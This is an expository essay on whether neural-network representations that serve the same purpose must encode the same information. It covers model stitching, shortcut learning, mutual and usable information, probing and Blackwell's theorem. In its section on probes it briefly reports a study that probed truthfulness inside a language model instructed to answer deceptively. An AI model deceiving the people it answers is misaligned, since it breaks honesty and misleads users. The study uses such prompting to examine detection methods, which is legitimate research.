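# Functional similarity and shared information: whether two representations that serve the same purpose must encode the same content

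## The claim that same use means same information

Functional similarity is the degree to which two representations support the same outputs or can replace one another in use. A representation here is the pattern of internal values that a system produces for an input and uses in its later stages. Researchers who compare artificial neural networks measure functional similarity partly for its own sake. Many also take it as evidence that the networks hold similar information about their inputs, which is harder to measure. They disagree about how good that evidence is.

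If one system identifies birds in photographs by body shape and another by plumage, and the two do equally well on several thousand pictures, do they hold the same information?

All About Birds' *Building Skills*, a beginners' guide from the Cornell Lab, lists size and shape as one key to identifying a species and colour pattern as another. The Black-capped Chickadee is a tiny bird with a large head, a plump body and a short bill, and it has a shiny black cap and throat against white cheeks. Either its size and shape or its colour pattern may be enough to name it, so a system that uses shape and one that uses plumage can agree on every label. Yet an engineer who looked at the shape system's internal values might be able to work out the length of the bill but learn nothing about the colour of the cap, and the reverse would be true of the plumage system.

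The two systems would differ on a species whose shape and plumage suggest different answers. According to All About Birds' *Bird ID Skills* (2009), many watchers mistake the Ovenbird, a warbler, for a thrush because it is warm brown above and strongly streaked below. It has a warbler's compact body, short tail and thin, pointed bill. The shape system would probably identify it correctly, while the plumage system, if trained only on other species, would probably output "thrush". But if the test pictures include no Ovenbirds, the two systems can have identical scores.

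The contrast between shape and plumage comes from Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They count two such models as different because the models base their predictions on different patterns in the input. A cue is a feature of the input that a model uses in this way, such as shape or colour.

### Layers, activations and training

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network as a chain of functions, called layers, written f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …). Each layer takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. In a network that identifies species from photographs, the first list holds the brightness and colour of every pixel, and the last holds one score for each species. The species with the highest score is the network's answer. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the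 full list it produces for an input is the representation of that input at that layer. If a thousand photographs are run through a network whose fifth layer has 512 units, the representations at that layer form a table of a thousand rows and 512 columns.

Much of a layer's computation is a linear map, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. With inputs 3 and 5 and weights 2 and −1, the output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1. (Practitioners usually add a constant to the sum and still call the map linear.) Such a map can rotate, stretch, mix or discard values, but it cannot compute whether exactly one of two features is present. Networks can compute things like this because they apply a simple non-linear step between linear maps, such as setting every negative value to zero.

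The weights usually start out random. Training changes them little by little to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of labelled examples. In classification, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. In base 2, the loss is 1 for a probability of one half, 2 for a quarter, and 0 for certainty. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of inputs on which the top-scoring answer is right. If two networks choose between two species, and one always puts 51% on the right species while the other always puts 99%, they have the same accuracy but very different losses.

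*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) joins the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another through a simple trainable map. The weights of both networks are frozen, or held fixed, while the map is trained, so the networks being studied don't change. Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from this experiment, called stitching.

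Because the layers form a chain, those after the fifth receive information about the photograph only through the representation at layer five, and the whole argument depends on this. If the later layers name the bird reliably, that list of numbers must contain information that distinguishes the species.

### The claim, its motive and its opponents

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023; first presented in 2022) wanted a way to tell when networks use two representations for the same or similar purposes. They thought measures of geometric closeness were too narrow, since two networks might store information in analogous ways without being numerically alike. They thought purpose was a better guide, because if two representations can serve similar purposes, then "in some sense they encode similar information". Knowing about similar information mattered to them because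 it "could be useful for soft guarantees of safe, fair, or robust AI".

They do not explain how such a guarantee would work, but an example might look like this. Suppose a hospital has spent a year examining a diagnostic network and is satisfied that it relies on signs of disease and ignores the patient's sex. A supplier then offers a newer network. If a quick comparison showed that the new network encodes similar information to the old one, some of the hospital's confidence could carry over without another year of work. The guarantee would be soft, since the two networks' information might still differ in some ways and a network can misuse good information. It would still be useful, provided the comparison does detect similar information.

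Hernandez and colleagues' definition concerns what the models do use the representations for, but their reason for caring about it concerns what the representations can be used for. The two can differ, which matters later. For example, the shape system might carry the colour of the cap through several layers simply because nothing in training removed it, and its own last layers might give that colour no weight. Its representation could then work well in a plumage-based system, for a purpose the shape system never used it for.

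Others shared Hernandez and colleagues' general view, though Hernandez and colleagues suspected from their own results that stitching may not always measure similarity accurately. Bansal and colleagues offered their experiments as quantitative support for the intuition that "good networks learn similar representations", but qualified it by saying that the internals of networks often end up similar "in a certain sense". Smith and Marcu (2024), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, present the intuition without that qualification. They say that people who use stitching to compare information reason that two models which classify samples in the same way must be capturing the same information.

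Smith and Marcu deny that same use means same information, and made the case at greater length with Mannering a year later. They argue that "models can be functionally aligned, but represent very different information". To support this, they stitched together networks that had learned to rely on different cues, then networks that had learned entirely different tasks. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree that high similarity in such cases is misleading. They argue that a meaningful notion of functional similarity should reflect how far two models rely on similar cues.

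Part of this disagreement is about what "information" means. Smith and colleagues call two representations similar only if they capture the same information, by which they mean patterns in the input. Someone who defined information as whatever narrows down the right answer could accept all of their experiments and still keep a version of the older claim. But the choice of meaning has practical consequences, whatever terms people use.

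### Why the difference matters: shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it guessed at random, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

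At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: sort by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Distinguishing these rules requires a picture that breaks the pattern, just as an Ovenbird is needed to distinguish the two bird-naming systems. Testing more pictures of the same kind would not have helped, however many were used.

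The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. If, hypothetically, 90% of scans from one hospital and 10% from another show pneumonia, a system that reads only the token and gives the more common answer for each hospital will be right 90% of the time without learning anything about lungs.

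Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the range of cases the user has in mind. Plumage is a good cue to species, but many birds have different plumage outside the breeding season. If all the training photographs were taken in spring, the plumage system may do as well as the shape system until autumn, then fail on birds it used to label correctly. The shape system would work about as well as before, and the user could not have predicted this difference from the spring scores.

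*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives examples of this problem from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and clinical risk prediction from health records, so it is not confined to a few badly assembled datasets. In each field, the same training pipeline can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the training domain that the developers kept back for testing) but behave very differently in deployment. Klabunde and colleagues also caution that two models may look functionally similar on a given set of inputs only because those inputs are easy to classify.

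If functional similarity implies reliance on the same evidence, a match between the hospital's new diagnostic network and the old one is reassuring. But if it implies only that both networks can separate the sick from the healthy on the scans at hand, the new one could match the old one just as closely while relying on metal tokens.

### The argument for the claim

Despite such cases the claim has a respectable argument behind it. None of its defenders sets the argument out formally, but it can take this form:

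1. A representation is useful for a task only through the information that it carries.
2. Two representations that are equally useful for a task must therefore carry the same relevant information.
3. So the two representations encode similar information.

The first line is hard to deny if "useful" means better than the best guess one could make without the representation. The definition needs this baseline because a system that labels every bird a sparrow will be right 70% of the time in a garden where 70% of the birds are sparrows, even with no information about any particular bird. If later layers improve on that guess, the representation must contain information about the bird, because those layers have no other source. Under this line, information is necessary for success but not sufficient. A representation might hold the species in so tangled a form that no layer of realistic size could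 extract it. The argument still holds in that case, because it only infers information from usefulness.

The first problem with the argument is the word "same" in its second line. Suppose the shape system and the plumage system each label 80 of 100 bird pictures correctly but get different sets of 20 wrong. They are equally useful by accuracy, but a user can learn different things about a given bird from each, so the scores could show at most that the two carry similar amounts of information. Requiring the same answer on every picture would rule out this case, but two systems can agree on every label while one encodes facts about bills and the other facts about feathers. The argument doesn't specify, as it needs to, whether these facts count as the same information because each settles the species, or as different information because each describes a different part of the bird.

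The other weak point is the word "relevant", which appears in the second line of the argument but not in the third. Two representations might contain the same information about the species but differ in everything else they encode, such as the season, the background or the bird's posture. It is not obvious that they encode similar information overall. Some recent papers therefore keep the qualification. *KLAS* (2026), a paper on joining networks to trade accuracy against computing cost, infers from high functional similarity only that one network's representations contain enough task-relevant information for the other. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define strict functional similarity as holding identical information about the task. Two models can meet this condition, they note, and still differ in which task-irrelevant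 details they discard.

Keeping the word "relevant" leaves open what counts as relevant. If a cue is relevant whenever it helps predict the answer in the data at hand, then plumage and shape are both relevant to species, and a metal token is relevant to pneumonia. The token carried real information about the disease in that network's training scans, but it would carry none in a hospital that did not use it.

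## What "the same information" can mean

*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out that people cannot usefully argue over whether two pieces of information differ until they agree on what would make them the same, and then proposes its own definition. The dispute over functional similarity involves at least five definitions. "The same information" can mean that two representations hold equal amounts of information, that they hold the same information about the label (the right answer for each input), that they hold the same information about the whole input, that the two systems rely on the same cues, or that a predictor of limited ability could get as much out of one representation as out of the other. The same pair of representations can count as the same under some of these definitions and different under others.

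### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a measure of uncertainty that he called entropy. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a number that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 has an entropy of 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because someone who expects heads is rarely surprised. Each term in the entropy formula contains the same logarithm as the classification loss, so entropy is also the lowest average loss that someone can reach if they know how often each value occurs but nothing about the particular case.

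Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In the example of the metal token on X-ray scans, the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals are 90% and 10%. If each hospital supplies the same number of scans, half of all scans show pneumonia, so a doctor who has not yet looked at a scan has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it shows pneumonia. Once she recognises the hospital from the token, she has 0.47 bit left, so the token carries 0.53 bit about pneumonia. Mutual information is symmetric, so she would learn just as much about which hospital sent the scan from a diagnosis.

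Conditional mutual information is what one variable still tells us about a second once we know a third:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

If the paperwork already names the hospital, the token adds nothing, and its conditional mutual information with the diagnosis is zero. But knowing a third variable can also make the first more informative. When two fair coins are tossed, one coin alone gives no information about whether they match, but it gives a full bit if the other coin is already known. So subtracting the conditional mutual information from the unconditional does not reliably measure the overlap between two variables. For the coins, it would give an overlap of minus one bit. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) raises this objection, because the subtraction mixes information that each variable has on its own with information that only the pair has.

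### Equal amounts

The weakest of the five definitions compares only how much information each representation carries. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) gives an example in which the amounts are equal but the information differs. An unknown has four equally likely states, written ab, aB, Ab and AB. One source reveals whether the first letter is a capital, and another reveals whether the second is. Each source supplies exactly 1 bit about the unknown, but learning one bit reveals nothing about the other.

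This is a general feature of Shannon's measure. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) points out that his theory deals in quantities and deliberately leaves out what the information is. So if an engineer finds that two networks' representations each carry 3 bits about a bird's species, she still doesn't know whether the second carries any information about the species that the first lacks.

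### The same information about the label or about the whole input

According to *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023), Shannon also treated the information in a variable as the variable itself, up to a relabelling of its values. On this account, two variables are the same information when a one-to-one function turns each into the other. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (2007) likewise counts two variables as carrying the same piece of information if anyone who knows the state of one can infer the state of the other. In this sense, a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit are one piece of information, and so are a network's representation and a rotated copy of it.

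When the number of possible inputs is finite and the system always represents the same input the same way, the information in a representation is determined by which inputs it separates and which it groups together. Suppose the input is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the task is to say whether it is 3 or more. Representation A divides the inputs into {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, while representation B divides them into {1, 2}, {3} and {4}.

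A and B both solve the task, and they carry the same amount of information about the input. Identifying the input takes 2 bits. A leaves 1 bit of uncertainty when the input is 3 or 4, which is half the time, and none otherwise. On average it leaves half a bit, so it carries 1.5 bits, and the same calculation gives 1.5 bits for B. Together they identify the input exactly, so they carry 2 bits. Since their separate amounts add up to 3 bits, they must share 1 bit, and each has half a bit that the other lacks.

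The shared bit is the answer to the task. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott* describes Shannon's method of finding it, which is to find the finest division of the inputs that someone could work out from either representation alone. Here that division separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4.

Do A and B hold the same information, then? About the label they do. Someone who has A learns nothing more about whether the input is 3 or more by looking at B, and the reverse is also true. This is the strict functional similarity of Almudévar and Ortega, who write it, for representations Z₁ and Z₂ and a task Y, as

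I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity by replacing the task Y in this condition with the whole input X. They treat this stricter condition as the special case in which the task is to reconstruct the input. A and B fail it by half a bit in each direction, so they do not hold the same information about the input.

If neither representation adds anything to the other about the label, then they also hold equal amounts of information about it. One can see this by counting what the pair holds jointly in two ways, starting from either member:

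I(Y; Z₁) + I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₂) + I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂).

When both conditional terms are zero, the other two terms must be equal. But they can also be equal when the conditional terms are not zero, as in the example with capital letters, where both conditional terms are 1 bit.

Whether A and B carry the same information depends on which label one has in mind. Both answer "is it 3 or more?" equally well. If the task changes to "is it 1?", A still settles the answer, but B leaves half a bit of uncertainty.

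### What happens when the cues go together

In the second example, which is closer to the birds, every picture shows a square or a circle in red or blue. Half the pictures show squares, and half are red. One representation records only the shape and the other only the colour, so each holds 1 bit. How much they share depends on how often the two cues agree, counting a red square or a blue circle as agreement.

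| How often shape and colour agree | Information they share | Uncertainty about colour once the shape is known |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bit | 0.47 bit |
| Half the time (independent) | 0 | 1 bit |

If shape and colour always agree, they are the same information in Shannon's sense, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are. A system that senses shape but not colour then has complete information about colour. Something similar happens in real networks. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that linear classifiers could recover an object's usual colour from networks' representations of greyscale images. The signal was related to the object's identity, though identity did not fully account for it.

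At 90% agreement, if the label is the shape, someone who has the colour can still gain 0.47 bit about the label from the shape, while someone who has the shape gains nothing about it from the colour. The shape and colour share 0.53 bit only because they are correlated. In the example with four numbers, A and B could both answer one particular question with certainty. Here there is no question about the picture, however coarse, that a person could answer with certainty from the shape alone and also from the colour alone.

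The rows of the table use the same two representations and differ only in the collection of pictures. The three definitions so far all use probabilities, so under any of them, two representations may carry the same information for one distribution of cases but not for another.

### Relying on the same cues

Smith and colleagues want a comparison that would distinguish the shape system from the colour system even when shape and colour always agree. They use "semantic information" sometimes for the patterns in the input that a model uses to make predictions, and sometimes for the patterns that its representation captures. The two can differ, and the first is easier to define. A system uses colour if changing a picture's colour without changing its shape would change the system's answer.

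In the world where all squares are red and all circles are blue, the shape system and the colour system give the same output for every picture. Their representations hold the same amount of information, the same information about the label and the same information about the whole input. Yet if the systems were shown a blue square, the shape system would still output "square" and the colour system would output "circle". Blue squares have probability zero in that world, so no quantity computed from the probabilities alone can depend on how a system would respond to one. Finding out which cue a system relies on requires testing it on such a picture, or knowing enough about its workings to predict its output.

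When two features predict a label equally well, networks tend to favour one of them. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes experiments in which two features of each training image, such as shape and colour, both predicted the label perfectly. In every architecture it covers, one feature was much easier to recover from the network after training than the other. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, training on shape and texture together made texture harder to recover from one of the layers than it had been before training. Such a difference can be detected only with images in which the two features vary separately, because in the training images each feature can be inferred from the other.

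Reliance on a cue can also change while the representation stays the same. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested classifiers on pictures whose shape pointed to one class and whose texture pointed to another. Classifiers trained on four classes of picture got 81% of these conflicting pictures right by shape when texture had been no better than chance in training, but under 3% when texture had always matched the class. A similar test with ten classes of digit used simple classifiers on top of fixed representations. Their accuracy on conflicting pictures was 55% when texture had been uninformative in training, 37.5% when it had been right three-quarters of the time, and 0.5% when it had always been right. The 37.5% result suggests that reliance comes in degrees, with texture determining some answers and shape determining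 others.

This definition suits the hospital's worry about shortcuts better than the other four, but it is harder to apply. An experimenter can vary only the cues she has thought of, and she can't always vary one without changing another. In the pictures of stars and moons, for instance, swapping a star for a moon would also change the number of white pixels, unless she resized the moon to compensate.

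### Information that a limited predictor can use

Shannon's measures don't account for how hard information is to extract. An intercepted encrypted message contains, in principle, nearly all the information in the original, because unlimited computing power would be enough to break the code, but in practice it may be useless to the person who intercepted it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and propose a measure that depends on who is making the prediction.

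They begin by fixing a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f takes in a representation z and returns a probability for every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains, for this family, is the lowest average loss that any member of it can achieve:

H_V(Y | Z) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log f\[z\](y).

(Strictly it is the limit of what the family can approach, since there may be no single best member.) The same family also has a best score without the representation, H_V(Y | ∅), where the predictor can only give fixed probabilities. Usable information is the difference:

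I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

Xu and colleagues require every predictor family V to include predictors that ignore their input, so that a representation can never worsen the best score. If V contains every possible predictor, the measure equals mutual information.

An example with two coins shows how far the measures can diverge. Let a and b be the results of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let c be 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One representation stores a and b; another stores a and c. Each can be converted into the other, since a and b determine c, and a and c determine b, so they hold the same information by every one of Shannon's standards. Now suppose the task is to predict c with a linear predictor, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The second representation contains c, so the predictor's loss falls towards zero and the usable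 information is 1 bit. With the first, the best the predictor can do is give a probability of one half every time, so its loss stays at 1 bit and the usable information is zero.

A network with a non-linear step can compute c from a and b. If its next layer stores the result, the linearly usable information about c rises from zero to 1 bit. By contrast, no computation on a variable can increase its Shannon mutual information with anything else. Xu and colleagues see this difference as an advantage of their own measure. Networks turn raw pixels into features from which simple predictors can get the answer, but mutual information does not measure this improvement, because the pixels already contained all the information in the features.

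Mutual information is also very hard to estimate from samples when a representation has hundreds of dimensions, whereas researchers can estimate usable information by training a predictor from the chosen family and measuring its loss. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of this estimate. If the predictors are linear, the target is numerical, and the noise is assumed to be Gaussian with fixed variance, usable information amounts to the share of variance that a regression explains, multiplied by the total variance.

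"Equal usable information" still compares only amounts, so a linear predictor could obtain 1 bit from each of two representations, but a different bit from each. Almudévar and Ortega therefore apply their stricter condition to usable information as well, requiring that neither representation add any usable information about the task to the other. The result still depends on the family of maps allowed. They fitted maps from one layer's representation to another's across 58 image-classification models and measured how much of the second representation each map could reproduce. Rotations reproduced the least, rotations with a uniform change of scale reproduced more, and unrestricted linear maps reproduced the most. This order was guaranteed, because each family contains the one before it. But some representations can look distant when only rotations are allowed and nearly identical when any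 linear map is allowed, so a claim of similarity is incomplete until it names the family.

### Information present and information used

Recovering information from a representation does not show that the system uses it. Researchers usually test for recovery with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's frozen representations to predict a property of the input. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) examined what a successful probe implies. Their networks read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

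The researchers then trained probes to identify the tense of new sentences from the networks' representations. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network's training data had been all in the past tense, and 82.9% of the time when it had been an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would have scored 50%. The results were similar for the other networks, and for probes that identified whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

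Much of this information came from the word representations that the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random representations instead, the probes' accuracy for tense dropped to between 61% and 64%, though it was again about the same with and without variation in tense. They also built an artificial task in which the networks had to check only whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" at well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller representations retained less of this information, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep information that the task doesn't require.

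A failed probe does not prove that the system ignores the information either. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count the objects in simple images. The network keeps a separate list of values for each patch of the image, and the researchers copied some of these from one image's run into another's to see whether the count would change. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total from the values for a single object's patch more than 90% of the time, but replacing those values had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet replacing the values for one object could change the answer from 1 to 2. The probe may have done worse there partly because it was linear. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* also warns that a non-linear probe might recover more than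 its own results show.

In language models, the division between information that is present and information that is used is less sharp. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the internal values of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They broke these values down into many features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that weighed heavily in both the probe and the model's output changed the model's true-or-false answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that weighed heavily only in the probe still changed 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. When they repeated the test with five random seeds, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%.

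AlexNet and a later network, ResNet-50, mostly classify photographs by texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linear classifiers applied to AlexNet's convolutional layers, the earlier part of the network, could nevertheless recover an image's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture only 65.6% of the time. Accuracy for shape fell across the last layers, which suggests that those layers discard information about shape.

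## When equal usefulness guarantees equal information

"The same purpose" is as ambiguous as "the same information". An engineer who finds that two bird-naming networks have equally useful representations might mean any of the following:

- the best guesses from each representation are right equally often (equal accuracy);
- the two representations lead to the same answer for every photograph;
- the best probabilities that anyone could assign from each have the same average loss (equal expected loss);
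- some map converts one network's representation into a form that the other network's later layers can use without doing any worse (replaceability).

Two representations that always lead to the same answer must be equally accurate, but few other inferences from one meaning of equal usefulness to another are safe. Suppose a task has two equally likely answers. One representation always leaves an 11% chance of error. Another reveals the answer for half of the pictures and gives no information about the rest. Both have an expected loss of half a bit, but the best guess is right 89% of the time with the first and 75% with the second.

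The engineer also has to specify the tasks and data for which the two representations are equally useful. They may be equally useful for identifying the species in a photograph but not the season, or for spring photographs but not autumn ones. Most experiments test a single task on familiar data, but proving that equal usefulness means equal information requires equal usefulness across a much wider range of both.

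### Equal usefulness for every task

Two representations must encode the same information if they are equally useful for every task that can be defined on the input. To prove this, suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with positive probability, and each network always represents the same input in the same way. Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the two representations of an input x. "Equally useful" can mean that the best predictor for each task is equally accurate with either representation, where a predictor can be any function of the representation.

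One possible task is to name the value of f₁(x). Anyone who has the first representation can do this without error, by reading it off. Since the second representation is equally useful for every task, someone who has only the second must also be able to do it without error. So there is a function g with

g(f₂(x)) = f₁(x) for every input x,

and the second representation determines the first. If the task is instead to name the value of f₂(x), the same step proves that the first determines the second. The values of the two therefore correspond one to one, which makes them the same information in Shannon's sense.

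The proof uses only two tasks, but both are designed for the representations being compared. A hard task chosen for other reasons may not reveal that two representations encode different information. In the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 4, representation A does not distinguish 3 from 4, and B does not distinguish 1 from 2. Both allow 75% accuracy on the hardest possible task, naming the exact number. When the task is to name A's group, A allows perfect accuracy and B still allows only 75%.

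The assumption about probabilities limits the result to familiar data. In the earlier world of red squares and blue circles, shape and colour are equally useful for every task, but this is no longer true once the engineer includes blue squares.

Unlimited predictors cause a different problem. If a network produces a different list of activations for each of a thousand test photographs, the list identifies the photograph. All networks that do this hold the same information about the thousand photographs, however different the networks are. The result has more content when the predictors are limited. Suppose linear predictors do equally well from two representations on every numerical target. If the target is one unit of the first representation, a linear predictor can copy it exactly from that representation, so some linear predictor must also recover it exactly from the second. Repeating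 this for every unit gives a linear map from the second representation to the first, and the same argument gives one in the other direction.

Almudévar and Ortega prove the converse for their strict definitions. If two representations hold the same information about the whole input, neither adds anything to the other for any task whose answer the input determines.

### Noisy evidence and Blackwell's theorem

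An engineer who cares only about the label needs a version of this result for noisy evidence. Photographs of a single species vary, so the species determines only the probabilities of different representations. Statisticians call a table of these probabilities an experiment. It has one row for each state of the world, here the species, and one column for each observation, here the representation.

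Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares experiments using a method he credited to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. A decision problem is a set of possible actions, each with a loss that depends on the true state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using the first can attain any expected losses attainable with the second.

The theorem relates this comparison to garbling. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) calls one experiment a garbling of another if it can be reproduced by applying a fixed random rule, which doesn't depend on the true state, to the other's outcome. For example, suppose an instrument reports the result of a hidden coin toss and is wrong 10% of the time. Reversing one report in eight at random gives a report that is wrong 20% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.2. Green and Stokey's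 *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* (1978) writes the table for the garbled experiment as P′ = PB, where P is the original table and B contains the probabilities of the random rule. Checking whether a suitable B exists means solving a system of linear inequalities.

Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is more informative than another exactly when the other is a garbling of it. In 1951 Blackwell proved that an experiment is always more informative than a garbling of it, but he could prove the converse only for two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result beyond finitely many outcomes.

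If the second experiment is a garbling of the first, someone with the first can garble its outcome herself and follow whatever strategy she would have used with the second, so she can do at least as well. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse with an argument based on one by de Oliveira. As in the proof for deterministic representations, the possible actions are to announce an outcome of the second experiment. If someone with the first experiment could announce these outcomes with the same probabilities as the second experiment produces them in every state, her strategy would be a garbling. If she can't, the probabilities she needs lie outside the set she can achieve. That set is convex, since she can mix any two strategies at random, so a flat surface separates it from the probabilities she needs. The coefficients of that surface, read as payoffs, define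 a decision problem in which the second experiment does strictly better.

*On Experiments* (2025) defines "every decision" in the theorem as all sets of actions, all loss functions and all prior probabilities of the states. Green and Stokey note that a single prior is enough if it gives every state a positive probability. The losses may depend only on the action and the state, so if the state is the species, the theorem covers every decision about species but none about the season or the background.

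This is a much stronger requirement than carrying more information. In an example with three equally likely states, one test comes out positive with probability 0, 0.5 and 1, and another with probability 0.4, 0.51 and 0.6. The first carries 0.67 bit about the state and the second only 0.02 bit. Suppose a bet wins £2 in the middle state and loses £1 in either of the others. The expected gain from the bet is exactly zero after either result of the first test, but slightly above zero after a positive result of the second, so the second test is better for this decision. Blackwell worked out that a two-outcome test is a garbling of the first test if and only if its middle probability is exactly halfway between the outer two, as with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. He remarked that arbitrarily small changes destroy the relationship.

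### Two readings of one coin

If each of two experiments is a garbling of the other, they are interchangeable for every decision about the state. They can still hold different information about it, because the theorem depends only on each experiment's own table of probabilities, not on what someone could learn from seeing both outcomes.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and two instruments report the result. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both have the same probability of giving each reading for each side of the coin, so they are equally useful for any decision about the coin. Each reading carries 0.53 bit of information about the toss and leaves 0.47 bit of uncertainty.

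The readings nevertheless disagree on 18% of tosses. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is only 1.2%, which leaves 0.095 bit of uncertainty. When they disagree, the odds are even again and the uncertainty is a full bit. With Y for the coin and R₁ and R₂ for the readings, the average uncertainty that remains is

H(Y | R₁, R₂) = 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.26 bit.

So someone who already has one reading gains 0.47 − 0.26 = 0.21 bit from the other.

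Accuracy does not reveal this gain. With two readings, the best guess is right when both are right (81% of the time) and in half of the cases where they disagree (another 9%). The total is 90%, the same as with one reading. But the gain matters for some bets. A bet that wins £1 on a correct guess and loses £20 on a wrong one has an average loss of £1.10 with one reading, but an average gain of about 74 pence when two readings agree.

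If the second instrument merely copied the first, its table would not change, but its reading would add nothing. Comparing the separate tables therefore cannot distinguish a copy from an independent reading. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) traces this to Blackwell's condition, which requires only that some joint distribution with the given tables would make one experiment a noisy version of the other, though the actual joint distribution may be different. Using terms from the engineering of communication channels, *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) distinguishes stochastic degradedness, which depends only on the tables, from physical degradedness, which depends on the actual joint distribution.

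Green and Stokey describe the same gap in terms of which possibilities an observer can separate. If one observer separates every pair of possibilities that another does, she is better informed for any decision. But she can be better informed in Blackwell's sense without separating all of those pairs. Observers who each read one of the two instruments separate the cases by their own readings, and neither can reconstruct the other's division. Green and Stokey prove that for any two experiments that Blackwell's theorem ranks, one can construct a set of possibilities on which the better experiment separates everything the worse one does. However, this construction replaces the actual relation between the two observations with one chosen to make the result hold.

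Giving the same answer in every case does not guarantee that two representations hold the same information either. If one representation stores only the first reading and another stores both, and the first reading decides whenever the two conflict, their best guesses are identical on every toss, but the second representation holds 0.21 bit more. Even identical probabilities would not guarantee the same information. In the earlier task of saying whether two coins match, either coin alone always leaves the probability at one half, but the two together determine the answer.

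The two readings arguably do hold the same information. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) argues that unique information must be usable, so a variable that has any must do better than the other variable in some decision. Neither instrument does better than the other in any decision. On the paper's definition, the readings therefore share all 0.53 bit and neither has unique information. The additional 0.21 bit is synergy, which is information available only from both readings together.

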